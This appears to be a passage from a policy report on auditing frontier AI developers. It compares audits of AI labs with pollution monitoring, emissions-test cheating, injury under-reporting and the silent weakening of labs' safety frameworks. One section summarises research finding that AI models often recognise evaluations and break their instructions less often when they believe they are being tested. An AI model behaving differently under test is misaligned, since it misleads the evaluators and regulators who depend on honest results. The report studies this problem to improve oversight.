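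*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines four levels of assurance based on how thorough an audit is. The first level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The fourth is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

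The levels are useful because "audit" can otherwise mean anything from a week of interviews to permanent access. But they mainly measure how hard it is for the company to fool the auditor. The problem in Gujarat was that auditors often hadn't looked, not that they had been fooled, so deeper access would not have helped.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues consider how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. They treat the choice of reviewer, the scope of the review and the amount disclosed as separate decisions, and offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each. This makes it easier for a reluctant company to begin, but a company could also pick a distinguished reviewer, give it a narrow question and publish only one reassuring paragraph. And since companies would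 decide whether to adopt these options, the company under review would still choose its reviewer.

### The Assure Act

California may soon go beyond voluntary audits. In early December 2026, state lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report). The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

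An auditor who works inside the company could see things that one who visits once a year would miss. For example, an auditor at OpenAI could have asked why staff let testing continue after the alert of 27 June.

Resident auditors may come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since auditors who had been filing false reports quickly became more truthful when their incentives changed. Rotating resident auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would both help. AIAIAI.FYI's summary does not specify who would choose and pay the auditors, which will matter at least as much as where they work.

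A separate California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require independent verification of monthly safety reports from the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Auditors would have far more to check than they would in an annual audit, and a regulator would have far more to sample.

### Are there enough auditors?

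Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. These groups have an interest in saying so, but few organisations can test a frontier model for cyberattack or biological weapons ability, and many of the people who know how already work for developers.

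The shortage of qualified auditors is a good reason not to expect thorough audits of every developer next year, but a weaker reason to let developers choose their auditors in the meantime. Even if only three organisations are qualified, a regulator can exclude any with a financial interest in the developer and pick one of the rest by lot. A small pool also makes central payment more valuable, because losing one client out of five would hurt an auditor much more than losing one out of a hundred.

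Money is a smaller obstacle. The credits for METR's investigation cost about 0.08% of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which Illinois requires an audit. A levy on the largest developers could pay for a good deal of outside testing, even with the added cost of salaries and secure offices.

### Would random auditors leak secrets?

Developers have stronger reasons than textile plants to be careful about whom they let in. A visitor who copies a model's weights could give a rival, or a hostile government, something that cost billions of dollars to make. Details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. A company that can't choose its auditor loses one way of protecting itself against these risks.

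The regulator could vet auditors before they enter the draw, and let a developer object to one on specific grounds, such as recent work for a competitor. Auditors could do the most sensitive work on the developer's computers, so that no data leaves the company. Anthropic's framework already combines a strict duty of confidentiality with broad freedom to publish conclusions. Secrecy is therefore a reason to limit what auditors can take away, but not a reason to require that the developer hire them.

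Back-checks add to the risk, since a second team also needs access. Having the second team work from records that the first team left in a secure room may partly solve this.

### What would a back-check of an AI audit measure?

The back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment, procedures and units of measurement as the auditors. AI evaluators have no equivalent shared standards. A model's score on a test of hacking ability depends on the tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how skilled the testers are at bringing out its abilities, so two honest teams could get different results. A developer that knows about a test can also tune its model to do well on it.

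Some of an auditor's claims are easier to check than others, though. A second team could use logs and emails to check plain facts, such as whether outside testers had four weeks, whether they saw the version that customers later got, or whether anyone reviewed an alert. The procedural audits that Illinois requires would consist largely of such facts, so they would be the easiest to check again.

A regulator that rechecked one audit in five would learn little because there are so few frontier developers, but it could recheck part of every audit. Suppose an auditor reports 50 factual findings, five of which are false, and a second team checks ten at random. The team has about a 69% chance of picking at least one false finding. The auditor can't know in advance which ten will be checked, so it has a reason to get all 50 right.

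Test scores are in between. In one way they are easier to recheck than wastewater, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change from one week to the next. If the first team keeps the model version, the instructions and the full record of each attempt, a second team can rerun the test and check whether the reported score was real. It is much harder to tell whether the first team tried hard enough. A low score may mean the model is weak or the testers did poor work, and an auditor who wanted to please a developer could test without much imagination.

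AI regulators should be more cautious about copying the accuracy bonus than any other part of the Gujarat package. It paid auditors more for agreeing with the back-check, which made sense when the back-check was close to the truth. But an AI evaluator who finds a dangerous ability that the second team misses has done the better job, and would earn less under that formula. It would be safer to pay a bonus for any serious finding that another team can reproduce once it knows how.

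## When do firms game the test?

A test score can be misleading even if a second team of auditors confirms it. Volkswagen gamed the emissions tests that its diesel cars passed in American laboratories, and repeating those tests would have given the same results.

Firms gain the most from gaming a test when it measures only a small part of what the rule is meant to protect, they can predict when or how it will happen, and doing the unmeasured part properly would be expensive. A restaurant that knows the inspector comes on the first Monday of the month can save money by scrubbing the kitchen only the night before.

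### Cleaner air on monitored days

The EPA relies partly on monitors that run one day in six to decide whether American counties meet its limits on particulate pollution. In 1993 it estimated that running a monitor every day cost $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. The agency used to publish the next year's monitoring dates on its website, so a factory manager or a city official could look them up.

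Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure air pollution on days when monitors were off. Around sites that monitored the air only one day in six, the satellite detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything except the monitoring schedule follows a six-day cycle. The gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, and it did not appear around sites that measured every day.

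The gap in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the federal limit, and almost zero after a period of clean air. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so counties near the limit had the most reason to game the test. Local governments may have helped coordinate the gaming. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

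The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger gaps, with fine particulate pollution rising by about 9% on average when one-in-three-day sites were offline and by 4% when daily sites were. Of the sites with worse air on offline days, 18% would have gone from passing to failing if those days had counted. The inspectors did not find malicious behaviour at any particular site. The 4% rise at daily sites is hard to explain by the sampling schedule, since these sites have no scheduled offline days. State agencies might be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, which the inspectors consider a risk, or the equipment might break down more often in smoke and heat.

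### Volkswagen's test mode

American laboratories test a car's emissions on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds, so Volkswagen could predict the form of the test almost exactly. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on.

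In normal driving the emissions controls did much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. These sums are far larger than any penalty in SB 53, but the threat of them hadn't stopped the company from selling the cars for years, probably because it didn't expect to be caught. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

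### How carmakers flattered their fuel figures

Carmakers can do a lot to game a test without secret software. European fuel tests left them enough freedom to tape over the seams of the test car, remove its side mirrors and over-inflate its tyres. The carmakers also paid the laboratories that ran the tests.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-consumption figures with the fuel Dutch drivers bought. Their data came from a fuel-card company and covered 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers, most of whom drove company cars. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap grew to almost 55% for cars released in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since EU regulation began was false.

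The same laboratory test had been in use for about a decade before the gap between test and on-road results grew sharply. The growth came after the EU announced binding carbon limits in 2007 and several countries began to tax cars by their official emissions. No carmaker met the new limits when they were announced, and an unchanged fleet would have brought an average fine of 1,250 euros per car. The gap then widened at every large carmaker in the data. Company-car drivers may drive differently from other people, but this would explain the trend only if their driving had changed a lot over the period.

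In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming the test saved carmakers money and lowered car prices by more than the misleading figures cost buyers. Buyers came out ahead even when they were fooled, so they had little reason to complain, but the extra carbon emissions harmed other people. An AI developer's customers might similarly prefer a cheaper or earlier model to a properly tested one if the main risks fall on others.

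The gap grew much less in the United States, according to *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) by the ICCT, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests. The paper attributes the difference to American penalties for misstating fuel economy, which the EU had no central authority to impose. American rules on how to prepare a test car were also more explicit, so penalties may be only part of the reason.

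### Injuries that never reach the record

A test is especially easy to game when the company itself produces the data. In late 1981, American safety officers began checking a plant's injury records on arrival to decide whether to inspect it. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) compared 3,059 uninspected plants across states and industries with and without this procedure. Reported injury rates fell by 5% to 14% at plants potentially subject to it.

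A plant can lower its reported injury rate by preventing injuries or by not recording them, and this comparison can't fully separate the two. But under-reporting is common. When OSHA, the federal safety regulator, checked employers' records between 2009 and 2012, it found violations at nearly half the facilities it inspected. Workers' fear of reprisal was among the main causes of under-reporting.

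Some employers send in no injury figures at all. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in a 2021 report that OSHA had identified nearly 220,000 employers in 2019 that may have failed to report. OSHA cited 255 employers for this over almost two years. This weakens the case for sending inspectors to the workplaces with the most injuries. The better OSHA targets its inspections using employers' own figures, the more an employer gains by keeping those figures low.

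SB 53's incident reporting requirement creates a similar incentive. If regulators give more attention to developers that report more incidents, a developer that monitors its systems well will look worse than one that barely monitors them.

### Choosing the version that scores best

The best-documented case of test-tuning in AI concerns a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score earned by an unreleased "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. The released version later ranked 32nd. Meta said in its announcement that the tested version was experimental, but LMArena thought Meta should have made this much clearer.

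Shivalika Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Testing many versions and reporting only the best score inflates the result, even if nobody tunes the versions for the test. Suppose all 27 are equally good, but luck typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points. The best score will on average be about 20 points too high. A company that publishes only that score is reporting a real result that it probably couldn't repeat.

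On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer benefits from a low score instead, and a half-hearted test is enough to get one.

Safety tests can also give developers a target to aim for. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the honesty test MASK, just under xAI's limit of 50%. That one score proves very little, because xAI may have made the model more honest in general or only on questions like those in the test, and the score would look the same either way. A second honesty test that xAI had never seen could help distinguish the two.

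### Staying below the line

A company can also avoid a test by staying too small for it. In *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) studied American corporations with about $10 million in assets. Starting in 2004, corporations above that threshold had to file a detailed new form reconciling their accounts with their tax returns. The IRS also widened the gap between their audit rate and that of corporations just below the threshold, from 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points.

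Before 2004, the number of corporations fell smoothly as assets rose past $10 million. In 2004 and 2005, unusually many corporations reported assets just below $10 million and unusually few just above it. The pattern implies that corporations near the threshold reported about $500,000, or 5%, less in assets than they otherwise would have.

The firms seem to have been avoiding the audits rather than the form. The clustering vanished in 2009 and 2010, when audit rates above and below the line came closer together, although the form was still compulsory. Another type of company, the S corporation, whose owners pay the tax on its profits, had to start filing the form in 2006. S corporations were rarely audited on either side of the line, and they showed no significant clustering after the requirement began.

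Corporations just below the asset threshold didn't pay unusually little tax, so most were probably not hiding anything and just wanted to avoid an audit. An audit took an IRS agent about 67 hours and added about $50,000 to the tax bill on average. The corporations also seem to have held fewer assets, not just reported fewer. Those below the threshold in 2003 later had about $1 million less in assets than comparable S corporations. A threshold can therefore change how companies grow as well as what they report.

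SB 53 sets two such thresholds, at $500 million in yearly revenue and 10²⁶ training operations. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a developer staying below either one to avoid the law, but this would be hard to detect. The tax study had nearly 130,000 yearly returns from corporations with between $7 million and $13 million in assets, while only a handful of companies train models near 10²⁶ operations.

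Firms probably won't game the revenue threshold, because few would turn away customers to avoid publishing a framework, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together. The computing threshold is more vulnerable. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth below the threshold, would probably lose much less than a tenth of the model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. SB 53 counts later rounds of training, but not the extra computing a model uses while working out an answer, which can also make it more capable.

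A model below the threshold isn't evidence of avoidance, since developers have good commercial reasons to spend money on things other than training. The corporations in the tax study tolerated disclosure, which is most of what California requires, so avoidance may be more likely in Illinois once it adds a yearly audit in 2028. The European Commission can partly remedy avoidance by placing a model under the stricter rules even if it took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train.

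### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers built their test mode on purpose, but an AI model could acquire something similar without its developer intending it. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour in artificial exercises, which often look different from ordinary use. A model may learn to behave well in situations that resemble the exercises and less well elsewhere. The developer may honestly believe that the test results show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

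Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Given a random pair, one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models are probably better at this.

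A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing is harmless unless it changes how the model behaves. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence in 2025 that it sometimes does. In tests of whether models would secretly break their instructions, awareness of being tested made them less likely to do so. Good results in such tests may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. The experiments don't show by how much, because they too were artificial.

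Existing law on cheating in car emissions tests might not help much here. In July 2026 the High Court in London largely cleared five manufacturers in a case brought by owners of diesel cars. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge limited the term "defeat device" to devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making emissions controls work differently when they sense a test. The owners' lawyers said this definition was much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, and were considering an appeal.

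Under the judge's definition, a model that had accidentally learned to recognise tests would probably not count. SB 53 has a similar gap, since it exempts false statements about catastrophic risk that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published honest scores from such a model would not have lied. It would make more sense to base a rule on whether a model behaves differently in tests and in use, whatever the cause, and to require the developer to investigate any large difference. The developer might not know how to remove the difference, but regulators would at least know how far to trust the scores.

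### What makes gaming harder?

After the 2025 evaluation, the EPA agreed to limit its monitoring calendar to the agencies and laboratories that need it, which should make it harder for factories to plan around the monitors. This won't stop a state or local agency that wants its area to pass, because the agency has to know when to run its own monitors. The EPA Office of Inspector General also recommended regularly screening monitor readings against other pollution measurements, which would catch gaming by factories or agencies.

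The evidence for unannounced tests is better. In Gujarat, surprise back-checks were part of a package of changes that made auditors more honest. An AI regulator could test a released model without warning by opening an ordinary customer account. It would need skilled staff, and it would need legal protection because developers' terms of use may forbid the probing that a safety test involves. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to test without warning, because the regulator has to ask for access, which alerts the company. Surprising the developer also doesn't help if the model can recognise the test from its content.

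A week after the EPA accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices, it announced that it would screen cars for them, which requires tests that depart from the published procedure. To do something similar for AI, evaluators would need private tests that they replace regularly, and some tests that closely resemble real work. If a model did much worse on a private test than on a public one of similar difficulty, that would suggest the developer had tuned it to the public test.

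Continuous measurement removes the problem of timing, as Zou's finding of no gap at sites monitored daily suggests. Zou estimates that monitoring only one day in six saves about $12 million a year nationwide, compared with $48 million for the whole particulate network, so daily monitoring would not be prohibitively expensive.

Europe has tried continuous measurement on cars. New vehicles have had to carry fuel monitors since 2021, according to the European Environment Agency. ICCT's *On the Way to 'Real-World' CO2 Values?* (2026) used readings from about 8 million cars. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, New Energy World reports. That gap is much smaller than the 55% in the Dutch data, but the EU had also introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, so the monitors can't be the only reason for the difference.

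The same monitors measured the gap between plug-in hybrids' official and real-world emissions, but it still grew from 265% in 2021 to 400% in 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre against an official 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The official figure depends on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity, and carmakers want the EU to cancel a correction due in 2027. Until the EU corrects the rating, carmakers can meet their targets with emissions savings that are known to be overstated.

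Continuous measurement of an AI model would mean sampling its behaviour in real use and comparing it with the test results. Developers already keep many of the necessary records. A regulator would need access to a sample of these records, including some from internal use. It would also need strong protection for users' privacy and a rule about what happens when behaviour in use differs from the test results.

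Regulators can also check outcomes using data from a source other than the company. A safety regulator could compare an employer's injury log with hospital records or insurance claims, much as Zou compared ground monitor readings with satellite data. In AI, reports from organisations that models have attacked could serve the same purpose. This works for harms that happen often enough to count. Regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a test for catastrophic risk was any good, so they would have to rely on near misses, such as a model escaping a closed test environment.

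## Why do some firms produce safety paperwork that changes little?

Ritual compliance takes less effort than gaming a test, and often nobody involved means to deceive anyone. The most influential explanation comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who were writing about organisations in general.

### How policies drift away from practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and written procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not these help with the work. A hospital that abolished its safety committee would look negligent and might lose funding, even if the committee had never prevented an accident.

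Following every procedure exactly would interfere with the work, so organisations keep the procedures for display and let staff do their jobs much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and the word now covers any lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice. The gap can persist for years because hardly anyone looks for it. Managers trust the specialists to follow the policy, outsiders trust the managers, and close inspection would embarrass them all.

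Vague laws can encourage decoupling. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it largely unclear what employers had to do. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how they responded. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which showed outsiders that they were making an effort. An employer could do all this without changing whom it hired or promoted.

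In later research, Edelman and colleagues found that American courts increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to decide what the law required of them. The Supreme Court partly adopted this approach in 1998. It let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care, typically with a policy and a complaints procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

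SB 53 completed the first half of this process by requiring a practice that developers had invented. A court could complete the second half by treating a published framework as proof that a developer took care. SB 813, the Californian law on independent verifiers, creates a similar risk by making a recognised audit relevant evidence in lawsuits. A thorough audit deserves some weight, but the judge would have to ask what the auditor did.

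Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how checking can become a ritual too. In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors who can't judge the work itself tend to check the organisation's system for controlling it, and that organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. The procedural audits that Illinois will require fit this description well. Power's criticism applies less to the reformed audits in Gujarat, where auditors measured what came out of the pipes.

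### Two ways for a safety policy to fail

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company might skip the tests whenever a launch is running late, or it might run every test on time but use questions so easy or badly chosen that the results reveal nothing about the danger.

In a 2012 review of research on decoupling, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished a gap between policy and practice, where organisations don't do what they promised, from a gap between means and ends, where they do it but it achieves little. They argued that the second was becoming more common because outside scrutiny pushes organisations to keep their promises.

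An inspector who compares a company's records with its framework will catch skipped tests but will pass a company that ran useless ones. In their proposal for outside reviews, Homewood and colleagues likewise distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks.

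Even a compliance review can miss skipped tests if the reviewer examines the wrong evidence. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees only evidence of how the company intends to govern itself, such as public documents and organisation charts, which a decoupled company keeps in good order. The more demanding versions add internal reports and staff interviews, and the most comprehensive adds technical evidence such as monitoring systems and code.

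### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. A year or two earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Some AI developers have since borrowed the idea for their frameworks.

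The independent Nimrod Review (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the task as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the main contractor, left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", yet led its customer to believe that the work was complete. The ministry's project team didn't supervise the work properly, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, didn't check it properly.

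Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case for the Nimrod would have identified the risk of fuel reaching a very hot pipe and catching fire, and would have prevented the crash. The actual safety case failed because the contractor left much of the analysis unfinished and missed the most important danger in the part it did finish.

The Nimrod safety case had a list of hazards, many volumes of documentation and an outside adviser, all of which a law could have required. These helped little when the writers had settled on the conclusion before they started. The pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic could lead AI evaluators to do the same. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written with the people who operate the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases". The new name would remind writers to look for what could go wrong instead of collecting reasons for confidence.

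The Nimrod Review can't tell us how often safety cases fail, since it exists only because this one did.

### Laws that make firms write their own plans

A government that wants a factory to pollute less can require a particular filter, or it can set a limit on emissions and let the factory decide how to meet it. It can also make the factory study its own processes and write a plan to reduce pollution. This third approach is called management-based regulation, and SB 53 is an example of it.

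Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach should work better than the other two in industries where firms differ too much for one set of instructions and the regulator can't easily measure the result. Coglianese and Crum apply the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They compare management-based rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but keeps it under its owner's control, and consider fixed guardrails unrealistic for a technology that takes so many forms.

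A regulator that chooses this approach because it can't measure the result will also struggle to tell a plan that works from one that doesn't.

Evidence from American states is fairly encouraging. In the 1990s, 14 of them passed laws requiring factories to plan how they would prevent toxic pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that plants subject to these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it produces less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences between states' programmes, and found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution.

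So a law that requires little more than a plan can change what firms do. But American plants also had to report their toxic releases every year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, so anyone could compare a plant's plan with the pounds it reported releasing. Because the plants supplied those figures themselves, part of the improvement may have come from changes in reporting rather than lower releases. AI developers don't publish any comparable figures for catastrophic risk.

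Planning may also have paid for itself in some factories, since they had usually bought the solvent that escaped through their chimneys. By contrast, a developer that looks hard for dangerous abilities in its models is more likely to find a reason to delay a product. Frontier developers may therefore not respond to a planning law as well as chemical users did.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when firms keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

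These results are more compatible than they first appear, because a firm that promises something only to escape punishment achieves its aim by making the promise, while a firm that expects regular visits has to keep its promise. But facilities chose whether to commit, so the study can't fully separate the effect of surveillance from differences between the firms.

SB 53 does badly on both counts because it makes developers publish a framework under threat of a penalty and gives California little power to check whether they follow it. If AI developers resemble these facilities, those that published a framework before any law required one should follow it more closely than those that wrote their first one to comply with the law. Regulators should watch companies with a history of broken promises most closely, because self-regulation is likely to work worst at those companies.

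This evidence does not show whether management-based rules are better or worse than the alternatives. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) concluded that systematic research comparing types of safety regulation was lacking, and that many claims about their merits were anecdotal.

### How developers rewrite their frameworks

A company can close the gap between policy and practice by improving its practice or weakening the policy. Weakening the policy is easy for AI developers because they can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers weaken their commitments and whether they tell readers.

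Twelve developers had published a framework, and seven of them had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a section did not.

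For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64% of the 392 changes in revisions that came with an account, the reader would not. That figure includes changes where the account mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to it. The accounts missed 30% of the changes altogether.

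Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could tell from this that the schedule had changed, but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

| Revision | Material changes | Not fully identified | Not identified at all | Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved, as a share of those changed |
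|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
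| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account published | No account published | 65% |

Across all 12 pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 75% of these changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If we also count the 173 new commitments, that share falls to just under half of all material changes. We can't judge from these counts whether the new commitments make up for the changes to the old ones, because a promise to stop training matters more than a promise to hold another meeting.

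Some of the lost promises were important. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outran its safety procedures. In the second, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but it later made this discretionary and did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog. In June 2026 xAI replaced its 50% limit on the honesty test MASK with general criteria for acceptable risk. xAI's coding model had seemed to break that limit, and without it a critic could not make the same accusation about a new model.

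Meta was more open about a similarly important change. It wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### Is this decoupling?

Zhu argues that the pattern fits decoupling. On the strict count, accounts failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. If the people writing changelogs were simply overlooking details, they should have missed both kinds at about the same rate. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose.

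On the lenient count, however, the gap is small, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject about as often in both cases but were less clear about the direction of the change when they weakened a promise. The comparison also includes only 54 strengthened commitments. *Silent Revision* compares only documents, so it can't show whether anyone ran fewer tests. Deleting a promise that a developer never kept makes its paperwork more accurate without making its models safer.

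The coding also warrants some caution. A Claude model did the first pass, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Other runs of Claude models checked the coding, and no human except Zhu coded the changes independently. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%, so the lenient figure depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a change.

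Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but agreement about which ones the company had announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Still, on the strict count they put the share of changes not fully identified at 52% and 55%, against 58% under Zhu's coding of the same sample, so the broad finding probably doesn't depend on the coder. Nobody has done the same exercise for airlines or drug makers, so there is no way to tell whether 64% is unusual.

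Longer explanations don't seem to solve the problem. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words but fully identifies only 28 of 86 material changes. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, does better. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions and found all five material changes marked, while the written accounts published with it fully identified only three. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

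SB 53 requires developers to justify changes and the EU Code requires a changelog, but neither requires them to list each change. Zhu proposes that the law should require such a list and that it should say whether each change strengthens or weakens a promise. The list would take little work to produce, and without it an auditor could mistake a weakened promise for the original. It would not show whether the company keeps the promises that remain.

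### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little outsiders can learn when a company decides for itself whether a rule applies to it. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results, and notify applicants. It is only a loose guide to how frontier developers will behave, because it regulates employers rather than the companies that develop the tools, and addresses discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. But it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers have had time to study the results.

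For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Each of the about 95% of employers without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the tool it uses, or may not use such a tool at all. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one of them be covered, depending on how each describes its decisions. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which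 outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York, which is a real change in conduct whether or not it made hiring fairer. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

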